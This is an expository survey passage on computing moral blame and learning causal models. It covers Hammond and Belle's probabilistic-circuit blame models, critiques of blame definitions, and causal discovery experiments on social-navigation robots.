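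Under do-no-harm, this kind of error always makes the robot too permissive. Skipping a step has the same result as deleting it, and the test with the real model would also include that deletion. With the learned model, the robot can therefore miss a way of avoiding harm but cannot find one that doesn't exist. SAM's caution makes it safe for planning but less safe here. One recording of somebody shutting the door while the gate was closed would correct the mistake.

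Benninger found that even a correct model written by hand can have this problem. In one Sokoban puzzle, a train is about to hit a crate on the track. The player's plan is to move right twice and push a different crate up to its goal. If the player waited instead of making the first move, the remaining steps, moving right once and pushing up, would clear the track. But the standard model defines the second move as "move from the second square to the third". A player still on the first square cannot do that, so the program skips the move and then the push. The crash seems unavoidable, so the principle permits the plan.

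Benninger rewrote the actions as "move right" and "push up", with conditional effects that depend on where the player is. The planner then found a solution that also saved the train, but translating the puzzle into the planner's internal format took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07. It is debatable whether the original plan caused the crash, since the crate was on the track from the start and would have stayed there if the player had done nothing. The two versions describe the same game but lead to different conclusions about the crash because they differ in whether a move from a different square counts as the same action.

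## Learning a model of blame from recorded decisions

Algorithms such as SAM learn from recordings of what each action changed. Hospitals and companies keep a different kind of record, which lists a person's circumstances, what they decided and how it turned out. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, proposed using such records to learn models that show how much blame a decision deserves. As far as they knew, nobody had previously proposed learning models of moral situations and blame from data. In a longer version, *Learning tractable probabilistic models for moral responsibility and blame* (2021), they contrast their system with HERA, whose models and utilities people write by hand.

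### How much blame?

Hammond and Belle took their definition of blame from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose 2018 paper also defined intention. The "degree of blameworthiness" is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how much more likely the agent's action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have, and on how much more burdensome that alternative would have been for the agent.

`blame = increase in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost of alternative) / N`

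If the action made the harm less likely, the increase counts as 0, and the extra cost also counts as 0 if the alternative had a lower cost. An agent with several alternatives gets the highest score that any of them produces. The modeller chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any action, and a larger N gives the cost less weight.

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, but did nothing. Bob's choice raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, yet few people would blame him. If Bob's death counts as a loss of 95 and N is 100, his blame is 1 × (100 − 95) / 100 = 0.05. If N is 1,000, his blame is 0.905, and the definition does not determine which value is right.

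Blame is always for a particular outcome. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever cannot help five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. An agent who does nothing is not to blame for the five deaths. If pulling the lever has no drawbacks, the agent's blame for the sixth death is 0.8.

An action can score high on blame without being wrong. In the ordinary trolley case, a bystander who throws the switch is fully to blame for the death on the side track, because the definition ignores intentions and counts the five people saved only if they affect the cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner meant blame to be one part of a moral judgment, alongside causation and intention.

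They also point out that the agent's own probabilities may be the wrong ones to use. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug may honestly believe it is safe for a patient with a heart condition. To judge the doctor, we should use the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading the warnings. Records of earlier patients could supply such probabilities, which is a good reason to learn them from data.

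In Hammond and Belle's own example, Alfred is walking to work and deciding whether to go back for his umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.5, and if he goes back, he has a 0.5 chance of being late. Being on time has a utility of 2, and staying dry has 3. Going back therefore has an expected utility of 1 + 3 = 4, and walking on has 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

Suppose Alfred goes back and is late. Going back raised his chance of being late from 0 to 0.5, but his expected utility would have been 0.5 lower if he had walked on. With N at 2, his blame for being late is 0.5 × (2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.375. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller decide which consequences count as costs, whereas Hammond and Belle count the loss of expected utility across all outcomes in the model.

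### Turning records into a circuit

Calculating blame requires knowing how often each combination of circumstances, decisions and outcomes occurs. A simple table of frequencies soon becomes too large, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of rows. Hammond and Belle instead use a probabilistic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that computes the probability of any combination. They chose a type called a probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), to which people can add logical constraints that rule out impossible combinations.

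Suppose the records show that people fetch their umbrellas on two thirds of rainy days and four ninths of the others. Somebody adds two constraints: people get wet exactly when it rains and they have no umbrella, and they are never late unless they go back. Four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations, but these constraints leave only six. The circuit for this example begins with three branches:

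| Branch | Probability | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|
| No rain, no umbrella | 0.278 | Dry and on time |
| Rain, no umbrella | 0.167 | Wet and on time |
| Umbrella | 0.556 | Dry, with a 0.6 chance that it is raining and a 0.5 chance of being late |

The probability that somebody fetches an umbrella in the rain and arrives late is the product of the probabilities along the third branch, 0.556 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.167. The computer can answer a question such as "how likely is rain if somebody has an umbrella?" in time proportional to the size of the circuit. Calculating blame can take much longer because it involves adding up many combinations, but the program can skip any that the constraints rule out.

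### From frequencies to effects

The circuit describes what happened when people made their own choices. Blame depends on what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and the two can differ even in the umbrella example. People without an umbrella got wet on 0.167 / (0.278 + 0.167) = 37.5 percent of days. If somebody hid the umbrellas every morning, people would get wet whenever it rained, which is 50 percent of days. The recorded 37.5 percent is too low because people were more likely to leave their umbrellas behind when it wasn't raining. Rain is a confounder because it affects both the decision and the result.

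The remedy is to look at rainy and rainless days separately, then weight each group by how common such days are:

`P(wet if umbrella hidden) =`

`P(wet | no umbrella, rain) × P(rain)`

`+ P(wet | no umbrella, no rain) × P(no rain)`

The vertical bar means "given". With these numbers, the formula gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct. Statisticians call this back-door adjustment, because the confounder creates a second route between the decision and the result, and the adjustment blocks it. The effect of an intervention can then be calculated from recorded frequencies, without anyone having to carry out the intervention.

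It works only if the records contain enough information to close every such route. Hammond and Belle assume this, and show how the assumption could fail. Suppose Alfred can see from his window whether the bus is coming, and this affects both whether he goes back for his umbrella and whether he is late. If he goes back only when there is no bus, and would be late without the bus anyway, fetching the umbrella will appear to have caused the delay. Nobody could detect the mistake from the circuit unless the records included whether the bus was coming. Medical records could have the same fault. If doctors order an extra test mainly for patients who look very ill, but nobody records how ill they look, the test may appear to cause deaths.

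Another limit, which matters more for HERA's principles, is that Hammond and Belle's formula covers interventions on decisions but not on their consequences. Suppose Alfred cycles to work and wet clothes slow him down. Adjusting for rain will not show how much being wet delays him, because going back for the umbrella affects both how wet he gets and when he arrives.

Double effect requires this kind of intervention. In Mr. Smith's case, records from either version of the model would produce the same circuit. The circuit could show how much the lie increased his chance of exercising, but not whether his false belief made him exercise.

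### Three experiments

Hammond and Belle tested the system on three sets of records. For the first, they generated 100,000 synthetic cases of lung cancer from a published diagram of how doctors should investigate and treat it. The doctor can order a CT scan and a mediastinoscopy, a riskier procedure that examines the area between the lungs. If the cancer has not spread there, surgery is usually best, and otherwise radiotherapy is. The circuit reproduced the recommended strategy well, giving the correct decision the highest probability at every point.

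The second set came from more than 1,000 people playing a game in which they assigned tasks to virtual workers. Each of the 7,446 records gives the level of the game, the player's stated strategy, and ratings for the quality and timeliness of the work. Players also reported how happy they were with the result.

For the third, Hammond and Belle ran their own small survey about a trolley. The main and side tracks each held one person, five people, 100 people, or the participant's pet, best friend or family. Since the same characters could not be on both tracks, there were 30 situations. Participants could do nothing, flip the switch, push whoever was on the side track in front of the trolley, or sacrifice themselves and save everyone else. They knew the switch would work with probability 0.6 and the push with probability 0.8. The 360 answers amount to 12 for each situation.

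The table shows how well the circuits predicted records that the program had not used for learning. The fit is the average logarithm of the probability that the circuit gave each record, so numbers closer to 0 are better. The last row, calculated here for comparison, uses no records and gives the same probability to every combination that the constraints allow.

| | Lung cancer | Teamwork | Trolley |
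|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 100,000 | 7,446 | 360 |
| Yes-or-no variables | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Combinations allowed | 52 of 4,096 | 4,800 of 2,097,152 | 180 of 8,388,608 |
| Fit with constraints | −2.063 | −5.457 | −4.785 |
| Fit without constraints | −2.564 | −5.556 | −6.529 |
| Fit from constraints alone | −3.95 | −8.48 | −5.19 |

Constraints improved the fit in all three experiments and made the circuits smaller. The gain was slight in the teamwork data, because the constraints did little more than require each record to have one level and one rating of each kind. It was large in the trolley data, where the circuit with constraints gave a typical new record almost six times the probability that the other circuit did. But even with no learning, the trolley constraints, which people wrote in advance, would have given a better fit than the circuit that learned from the 360 answers without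 them.

### Learning what people value

If nobody supplies utilities, the system can also estimate them from the records by assuming that people choose better options more often. In the simplest version, people choose one option twice as often as another if it has twice the expected utility, though users can specify a different relationship.

Hammond and Belle could check this assumption in the teamwork experiment because the players had reported their happiness separately. The players did not obviously tend to choose the strategies that made them happier. The learned utilities were almost identical to how often each rating occurred, and the best rating for quality had only the third-highest utility.

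Hammond and Belle suggest that players may not have played enough rounds to find the best strategy, may have described their strategies inaccurately, or may have had little influence on the results. They still consider the assumption very plausible and say the data are not enough to refute it. That is fair, but the experiment did not support the assumption either, and it was the only one of the three in which real people reported how good the outcomes were for them.

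In the trolley experiment, Hammond and Belle compared the learned value of each character's life with how often that character survived. The two matched closely, but survival depended largely on the same choices from which the system had learned the values. They acknowledge that this favours a good match.

The assumption also affects blame. If many people make a certain decision, the system infers that it has a high utility, so the alternatives look worse and the decision receives less blame. A bad habit that everybody shares would be partly excused because it is common. Hammond and Belle warn that records of human decisions can contain unethical biases, and suggest that constraints might help to remove them. For example, they could have required human lives to take priority over a pet's. But a constraint in a circuit makes a combination of variable settings impossible, so entering a moral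 rule this way would imply that nobody ever breaks it.

### Do the blame scores make sense?

No agreed scale of blame exists to test the scores against, so Hammond and Belle checked whether blame was 0 where it should be and whether it rose and fell as they expected.

Some of these checks could hardly fail. The system correctly assigned no blame for a patient's death during diagnosis to a doctor who had not ordered a mediastinoscopy, but under one of the constraints, patients die during diagnosis only if they have a mediastinoscopy. Similarly, the system assigned no blame for deaths on the main track to flipping the switch instead of doing nothing, but under the constraints, doing nothing always kills the people on that track.

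A more informative check compared the two medical tests. A CT scan is more likely than a mediastinoscopy to give a false alarm and so deprive a patient of useful surgery. When the doctor ordered only one test, blame for the wrong treatment was 0.013 for the scan and 0.000 for the mediastinoscopy. In the teamwork game, failing to spread tasks evenly received a blame of 0.002 for missing the top timeliness rating. These differences are in the right direction but tiny.

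The trolley scores are larger. With five people on the main track and one on the side track, flipping the switch had a blame of 0.307 for the deaths of the five, because the switch might fail and participants could have saved the five for certain by sacrificing themselves.

In the most striking example, 100 people are on the main track, and the participant cannot tell whether the group on the side track is five strangers or the participant's own family. Hammond and Belle changed the chance that it was the family and left the rest of the learned model alone:

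| Chance that the family is on the side track | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the family's death after flipping the switch | 0.264 | 0.554 |
| Blame for the 100 deaths after doing nothing | 0.153 | 0.110 |

Blame for the family's death roughly doubles, as Hammond and Belle expected. Blame for the 100 deaths falls because diverting the trolley is now worse for the participant.

The sizes of these scores are harder to explain. If the switch works six times in ten, flipping it raises the chance that the family dies by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 in the first case and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the second, and blame should not exceed those numbers. To produce a score of 0.554, the system must have estimated that the switch works more than nine times in ten. There were only 12 answers for each situation, and not everyone chose the switch, so a few chance successes could have made the estimate too high.

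The scores for doing nothing look too low. Doing nothing always kills the 100 and self-sacrifice always saves them, so the blame before any discount should be 1. A score of 0.153 implies that the system valued the participant's life above the lives of the 100 by at least 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hammond and Belle do not discuss either discrepancy, so the direction of the changes is better evidence than the numbers.

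### What people had already written down

The trolley circuit's constraints left little of the causal model to learn. They permit 180 combinations of situation, decision and outcome. There are 30 situations, with four possible decisions in each. The constraints determine who lives and who dies if the participant does nothing or sacrifices themselves, so each of those decisions has one possible outcome. For flipping and pushing, exactly one of the two groups must survive, so each has two possible outcomes. That makes six combinations for each situation, and 30 × 6 = 180.

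The system then needed the records only to learn how often people made each decision and how often the switch and the push worked. Hammond and Belle had chosen those success rates themselves, so the system could learn something about people's preferences from the survey, but nothing about trolleys that its designers did not already know.

People also chose the variables in all three experiments. Hammond and Belle call it a critical assumption that every model the agent considers has the same variables with the same possible values. If nobody had recorded whether there was smoke in a house, neither their system nor HERA could have discovered that smoke mattered.

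The system also did not work out which variables cause which. Hammond and Belle assumed a fixed order in which circumstances come first, then a decision, then its outcomes. The program that builds the circuit does learn a structure, but it stores probabilities compactly, and its branches are not causal arrows. For example, the constraint that Alfred has his umbrella exactly when it rains holds whether rain makes him fetch it or fetching it makes it rain. Hammond and Belle state that learning such a structure is not a general method of causal discovery, and they left developing one to future work.

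Their system's advantage over HERA is that its probabilities come from experience. A HERA modeller has to state that an action leads to a result, whereas their system could learn from good hospital records how often it does. But the modeller's causal assumptions are harder to see. HERA modellers write them out as equations, while in their system some of them are implicit in the choice of what to record.

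### Later work on circuits and blame

Papantonis and Belle (2020), in *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models*, showed how to construct the structural equations of a causal model from a finished circuit, a PSDD. But the resulting causal graph could not represent noise, the unrecorded influences that causal models normally allow for. They called the usefulness of such circuits for causal reasoning "questionable" and noted that the programs that learn them are not designed to capture the process that produced the data.

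*Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) introduces a new type of circuit and the first polynomial-time algorithms for back-door adjustment on circuits. These could remove the slowest part of Hammond and Belle's calculation. But somebody still has to know which variables to adjust for, and a faster calculation would not correct the wrong answer about Alfred's bus.

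Beckers (2023) criticises Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blame in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, using the example of two snipers who shoot a victim through the heart at the same moment. If each was certain that the other would fire, neither shot made the death more likely, so the formula gives both snipers a blame of 0. Beckers argues that agents should first minimise the chance of the bad outcome and then, if possible, the chance that they themselves cause it. Each sniper could have avoided causing the death by not firing.

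Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a similar problem with fishermen who overfish together. If each expects the others to keep overfishing, each has little individual blame for the collapse of the stocks. In response, *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) defines blame for the group and then divides it among the members. The snipers as a pair could have let the victim live, so the pair has blame to be divided between them.

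Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that such a division may give more blame to whoever contributes more to a shared task. They adapted the measure to teams in which an AI system makes the easy decisions and passes uncertain cases to a person. In a test on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, a weak image classifier served as the AI system and a stronger one stood in for the doctor. Using the team instead of the stronger classifier alone lowered the score on a standard measure of accuracy from 0.896 to 0.831, and Qi and colleagues took this fall as the blame for introducing the team.

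Qi and colleagues then sorted the team's errors by whether the "doctor" would have avoided them. In 73 cases, the weak classifier made a mistake that the "doctor" would have avoided. In another 85, the "doctor" would have been wrong too, but the weak classifier had asked for help in only two of them. Qi and colleagues hold the AI system and the designers of its referral rule responsible for the other 83 as well, although asking would not have changed the result, because a responsible system should always consider whether a person could help. This makes responsibility depend on a standard of conduct as well as on causes. People have to supply that standard, and the researchers also drew the causal diagram themselves.

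More recent work has moved further towards calculating responsibility and away from learning the model. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they might incur. It shows that model checking for its logic is in PSPACE, and gives a method for computing Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no agent would gain by changing only its own. Model checking requires a finished model. Papantonis and Belle had instead suggested adding methods for learning causal relations to the programs that build circuits. They thought this was perhaps the most significant question their work had left open.

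## Mobile robots that infer causes by watching people

Papantonis and Belle wanted to combine their circuits with causal discovery, the use of algorithms to infer from data which variables affect others. Roboticists already run such algorithms on robots that move among people. They want the robots to navigate better, not to make moral judgments, but the robots do acquire causal models from observation, as HERA's developers had hoped.

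### Three variables and three possible graphs

Suppose a delivery robot records three things whenever it meets somebody in a corridor: whether it came near them, whether they stopped walking, and whether they looked upset. In this invented example, it has recorded 1,000 encounters. The table shows how many people looked upset:

| | Robot near | Robot not near |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 340 of 500 (68%) | 160 of 500 (32%) |
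| Person stopped | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Person kept walking | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

A standard algorithm called PC would analyse these records in three steps:

1. It links every pair of variables.
2. It tests whether each pair is independent, meaning that knowing one variable does not help to predict the other. It tests all the encounters together, and then those in which the third variable has the same value. If it finds independence either way, it removes the link.
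3. It turns the remaining links into arrows where it can.

People looked upset more often when the robot was near, so that link survives the first test. But among people who stopped, 80 percent looked upset whether or not the robot was near, and among those who kept walking, 20 percent did. The algorithm therefore removes the link between `near` and `upset`. The links from `stopped` to each of the other two remain, and three graphs fit them:

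- `near → stopped → upset`. The robot gets in people's way, and having to stop annoys them.
- `upset → stopped → near`. People who are already upset stop walking, and the robot catches up with them.
- `near ← stopped → upset`. People stop for their own reasons, which puts them in a bad mood and also lets the robot catch up.

The first two graphs are chains and the third is a fork, but all three can produce exactly the same records. In the first chain, the robot is near half the time, 80 percent of the people it approaches stop, and 80 percent of those get upset, so all three things happen in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 percent of encounters. In the fork, half of all people stop, the robot is near 80 percent of them, and 80 percent of them get upset, which also gives 32 percent. The other combinations match too, so recording more encounters would not show which graph is correct. Yet the robot upsets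 people only in the first graph, so a do-no-harm rule would require it to keep its distance only in that case.

A collider, in which two arrows meet, gives a different pattern. Suppose people stop either because the robot is near or because their phone rings:

`near → stopped ← phoneRings`

Across all encounters, the robot's position does not help predict whether a phone rings. Among people who stopped, it does, because if the robot was not near, the phone probably rang. This pattern identifies stopping as a collider, a common effect of the other two variables. In a chain or a fork, the outer variables would be dependent overall and become independent when the middle one is held fixed. The PC algorithm can therefore draw arrows to stopping from both the robot's position and the phone ringing.

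### People and algorithms with the same glass

In *Cause-Effect Perception in an Object Place Task*, Bahr, Maldonado and colleagues (2025) compared people with standard algorithms using a collider, a causal structure in which two variables affect a third. In virtual reality, 21 people moved a wine glass from one plate to another as fast as they could without breaking it, using a device that let them feel its weight. Heavier glasses withstood more force, and blue glasses were stronger than green ones, which were stronger than red. The program chose weight and colour independently, and both affected the glass's stability.

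Participants did three sessions of 80 trials and said after each session which properties they thought were connected:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and stability (a real link) | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| Colour and stability (a real link) | 24% | 43% | 43% |
| Weight and colour (no link) | 24% | 24% | Under 5% |

No participant would say which property was the cause and which was the effect, and they explained that they would need more data. PC and two other algorithms, FCI and FGES, recovered the correct graph fairly reliably from each person's 240 trials. The comparison favours the algorithms somewhat, because their data included each glass's exact breaking point, while the participants saw only whether it broke.

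Participants also tended to put heavier glasses down harder, especially in the last session, but none seemed to notice. A robot that measured their movements might therefore learn something they could not have told it.

Bahr and colleagues point out that causal discovery still has no working applications in robots that do everyday tasks on their own. Two reasons are that somebody has to supply the variables and that the algorithms' assumptions often fail in practice. The PC algorithm, for example, assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it.

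HERA's models violate this assumption. Mr. Smith's false belief, motivation and exercise always occur together or not at all. If an algorithm holds any one of them fixed, the other two cannot vary, so it would treat them as independent and delete links that exist. The links would be easier to learn if Mr. Smith sometimes disbelieved the lie or exercised without being told it.

### Time order and hidden causes

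Robots record events in order, which helps them tell causes from effects. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), an introduction to causal discovery from time series, traces the approach to Granger, whose work relied on the principle that a cause always comes before its effect. If the delivery robot's approach at one moment predicts that people will stop at the next, their stopping can't have caused that approach. Time-series algorithms can also represent feedback between exercise and health, because they use a separate variable for each day.

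Knowing the order also leaves fewer graphs to consider. In *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025) allow arrows only from a robot's current state and commands to its next state. With three state variables and two commands, that leaves 15 possible arrows. Since several graphs may still fit the data, they estimate a probability for each arrow instead of choosing one graph, much as HERA's doxastic models spread belief over several models. But they base these probabilities on how strongly a neural network's predictions depend on each input, a method they acknowledge was not designed to test for causes.

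Time order does not rule out confounders. If a fire alarm makes people stop after one second and look upset after five, stopping will seem to cause distress unless the robot also records the alarm. FCI and some time-series algorithms allow for hidden common causes. When the data fit both one variable causing another and a hidden variable causing both, these algorithms mark the link as ambiguous. Five such links, with two readings each, would leave up to 32 possible graphs.

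Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, give an example in which one omitted variable reverses the conclusion. In their simulation, a robot has to cross a busy junction between two corridors. When the gap ahead is too narrow, it flashes a light with a probability of 65 percent, and pedestrians move out of the way. In some episodes, there is also luggage at the junction, which stays where it is. The table shows how often the robot got through in time:

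| | Light | No light |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 episodes | 24 of 38 (63%) | 52 of 62 (84%) |
| Without luggage | 19 of 19 | 51 of 52 |
| With luggage | 5 of 19 | 1 of 10 |

Luggage makes the robot more likely to flash the light and less likely to get through, so a robot that looked only at the totals would conclude that the light lowers its chances by 21 percentage points, and would stop using it. Baldo and colleagues corrected for this with the back-door adjustment that Hammond and Belle used. The light appears to raise the chance of success by 2 points without luggage (71 percent of episodes) and 16 points with it (29 percent), for a weighted average of 0.71 × 0.02 + 0.29 × 0.16 = 0.06, or 6 points.

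The reversal is a good warning, but the gain is uncertain. Only 29 episodes had luggage, and if the light made no difference in them, a gain at least this large would still appear by chance about 30 percent of the time. The simulated pedestrians also always obeyed the light.

Baldo and colleagues wrote the graph themselves, based on the rules of their simulation. Before running a learning algorithm on the 100 episodes, they specified that luggage and initial crowding had no causes and that getting through had no effects. The algorithm found five of their six arrows and added one they had left out.

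### Settling the direction by acting

A robot can also intervene. If the delivery robot tossed a coin to decide whether to approach each person, nothing about that person could influence its choice. Approaching people would still make more of them stop and get upset if the first chain is correct, but would make no difference under the other two graphs. The robot could therefore answer the moral question that 1,000 passive observations left open, although it could not tell from the coin tosses which of the other two graphs is right.

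*From Continual Learning to Causal Discovery in Robotics* (2023) proposed that a robot work this way all the time, relearning its causal model every few minutes from its observations and its own interventions. CAnDOIT, an algorithm from 2024, combines data from observations and interventions. For each variable that the robot sets, it adds an artificial variable representing the intervention, with an arrow to the variable being set and no arrows from the rest of the system. It can then analyse all the data together while keeping the variable's normal causes in the model.

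CAnDOIT's developers compared it with the algorithm they had based it on, using random systems of five to twelve variables, most with one to three hidden common causes. The older algorithm received 1,300 observations, and CAnDOIT received the same amount of data, made up of 1,000 observations and 300 measurements taken during interventions. The developers intervened on variables whose links the older algorithm had marked as ambiguous. *New paper in Advanced Intelligent Systems*, a summary from the developers' laboratory, L-CAS in Lincoln, reports that using both kinds of data improved accuracy in these systems and in a standard test with a simulated robot hand.

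### From the laboratory to a poster session

Until recently, roboticists usually collected data and then looked for causes on another computer. *ROS-Causal* (Castri, Beraldo and colleagues, 2024) presented software that lets a robot do both itself. ROS stands for Robot Operating System, the standard software framework in robotics.

In *Experimental Evaluation of ROS-Causal in Real-World Human-Robot Spatial Interaction Scenarios*, Castri, Beraldo and colleagues (2024) then tested ROS-Causal with 15 people. Each person walked between four goals in a small room for five minutes while a robot drove along a rectangular path and got in their way. The robot used its laser scanner to calculate the person's walking speed, distance from the goal and risk of collision. The researchers expected distance and risk to affect speed, and speed to affect both of them. The graph they published for one participant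 showed these links, as did the graph from an earlier simulation.

This result shows that the software works on a real robot, but the robot had little to discover because the researchers had already chosen the three variables and knew which causal links to expect. The algorithm can discard variables it does not need, but Castri, Mghames and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Enhancing Causal Discovery from Robot Sensor Data in Dynamic Scenarios* as starting from a "prefixed set of variables". The software also calculates distance and risk from the person's recorded movements, so some of the links may result from those calculations as much as from the person's behaviour.

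Three members of the same group later published a more ambitious system. Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, wanted a robot to predict where crowds would form and plan its route accordingly. They used six variables: the time, the place, how crowded it is, whether there are unexpected obstacles, the robot's speed and how much battery power it uses. They simulated a poster session and a buffet at a conference, recorded an hour of data from each, and ran an algorithm called J-PCMCI+. It found this graph:

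`time, place → crowding`

`crowding, obstacles → speed`

`speed, obstacles → batteryUse`

The planner uses these links to score each stretch of a route, adding the distance, ten times the expected crowding and five times the expected battery use. It then chooses the route with the lowest total. The researchers set the weights of ten and five, which determine how long a detour the robot will take to avoid disturbing people.

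In 200 simulated trials per scenario, this planner reached its goal more often than two ordinary planners and stayed further from people. It also did better in a simulated airport, where it kept the graph from the conference and used two minutes of new data to update only the probabilities. In another simulated test, adjusting for obstacles as a confounder made predictions of battery use more accurate.

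The researchers then tested a real robot with 20 volunteers, who queued at posters or moved between food stations. Again, they kept the graph and used two minutes of observations in each setting to update the probabilities.

| | Ordinary planner | Causal planner |
|---|---|---|
| Poster session: waypoints reached | 3 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Buffet: waypoints reached | 2 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Poster session: length of planned route | 21.5 m | 36.8 m |
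| Buffet: length of planned route | 19.2 m | 30.6 m |

With the ordinary planner, the robot took the shortest route, drove into the crowd and aborted the trip, while with the causal planner it took a detour and arrived. The difference is large, but each planner was tested on only one route in each setting, and Castri and colleagues leave repeated trials to future work.

The causal graph matters more than the detour for the question of where causal models come from. The researchers report that the graph matched the dependencies they expected. They had also chosen an algorithm that lets time, place and obstacles influence the other variables but not be influenced by them, so the data could determine direction only among crowding, speed and battery use. The data came from a simulation in which programmers had already made crowds depend on time and place, and battery use depend on speed and obstacles,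 so the algorithm recovered causal links that people had written into the simulator.

The volunteers' behaviour could change the probabilities in the causal graph but not its arrows. If curious visitors gathered around the robot, the robot would be causing the crowd, and the fixed graph has no arrow for that. Castri and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of behaviour, such as people deliberately blocking the robot, would require learning the graph's structure again. They kept the graph fixed because learning one from real people would have taken about two hours of recording, and they consider such data costly and potentially unsafe to collect.

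### A human judgment as a variable

*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a causal model that includes what people think of a robot. The researchers used 2,964 short recordings of 60 people following a robot through a virtual warehouse, each with a rating of how competent the robot seemed. Collecting the ratings took months, but there were too few to learn a reliable graph, so the researchers drew the graph by hand and learned only the probabilities from the data. They mention earlier work that learned a graph from 20,000 samples.

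When the model predicts a low rating, it searches for the smallest change in the robot's movements that should produce a high one. In an online study, the average rating of movements that the model had correctly identified as poor rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5.

Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, put a reduced version of this model on a real robot. It took over from the ordinary navigation software whenever the predicted competence fell below 50 percent. Its judgments agreed closely with the researchers' own ratings of 57 short recordings, with a kappa of up to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But its effect on the robot's movements was mixed:

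| | Straight | Corner | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted competence, ordinary software | 93% | 25% | 74% |
| Predicted competence, with causal model | 81% | 65% | 88% |
| Path efficiency, ordinary software | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Path efficiency, with causal model | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Path efficiency compares the straight-line distance with the distance the robot travelled. The model helped most around obstacles. On straight stretches, it made unnecessary corrections, and it sometimes steered the robot towards a wall. Diehl and colleagues had left walls out of the graph to keep it small, and one of their own 20 test scenarios had shown the same fault. The smart home model also lacked a relevant variable, smoke, but here the omission was deliberate.

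A rating of competence is far from a moral judgment, since a robot can look competent while doing something wrong. But the study shows that a causal model can include a person's reaction if somebody collects enough ratings.

### Learning what harm is by watching it

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (2016), Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues proposed that robots could learn about harm directly from people's reactions. In their example, a robot watches one agent hit another, who cries out in pain. The robot recognises the pain from the second agent's voice, face or posture, and sees who did the hitting. It can then lower the value it gives to hitting, expect the first agent to hit again, and remember that hitting leads to pain. It could later search these memories backwards from an outcome to find the actions that lead to it.

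To identify the causal link, the proposal relies on what psychologists call causal perception. People watching simple shapes move on a screen see one shape push another, or chase it angrily. Because this impression follows strict visual rules, Balkenius and colleagues suggest building those rules into the robot's vision. They cite a study in which a model based on physical features such as force and distance correctly predicted, in 80 percent of trials, which of two harmful actions people would consider worse.

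This would spare people from entering the value of every harm by hand. However, the same visual rules can find a cause where there is none, as when shapes in an animation appear to push each other. Pain is also an imperfect sign of wrongdoing. A robot in a clinic that watched children cry at their vaccinations would lower the value it gave to injections. Balkenius and colleagues expect a robot to learn such distinctions with experience, as people learn to tell a playful punch from a malicious one, but they had not built such a robot.

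### What the sensors leave out

Distance and speed are easy to measure. Deceit and consent are not, and this can damage a causal model even when the algorithm makes no mistakes. Suppose a robot tried to discover the causal model of Mr. Smith's case. It could record what it told him, whether he exercised and how healthy he was, but it has no sensor for false beliefs. With good data, it would find this graph:

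`lie → exercises → healthy`

This graph is correct, since lying to Mr. Smith does make him exercise, and the robot could use it to predict his behaviour perfectly. But it omits his false belief, which was the only bad consequence in HERA's model, and without that consequence the principle of double effect permits the lie.

Better sensors might detect some harms, such as distress, but people may not want robots to have such sensors. In the ROS-Causal experiment, the researchers recorded only laser readings, not faces, to avoid collecting sensitive data. The robot could detect that somebody had slowed down but not whether they were frightened.

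Some robots might add missing variables themselves. *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables* (2024) describes an agent that steps forward and bumps into a barrier it did not expect. Its touch sensor reacts and the distance ahead does not shrink, so it adds a hidden variable to its model to explain both. This works for barriers because they disrupt the agent's predictions, but a successful lie would not disrupt the robot's predictions, since Mr. Smith would exercise as expected.

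### Tendencies and single cases

The graphs in these studies describe what generally happens. Crowding tends to slow the robot down, but on a particular afternoon it may have slowed down because of a suitcase. Moral principles usually concern individual cases like this. HERA's version of double effect depends on whether a particular harm would have happened without a particular action, and its equations give a definite answer because a modeller has specified exactly which effects follow from which causes.

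Learned probabilities may not show how an action affects each person, even if they come from a perfect experiment. Suppose a robot beeps at random people in its path, and half of them step aside, as do half of the people it doesn't beep at. This has at least two possible explanations. The beep may affect nobody, and half of all people would step aside anyway. Or it may make half of them step aside when they would otherwise have stayed, and startle the other half into standing still when they would otherwise have moved.

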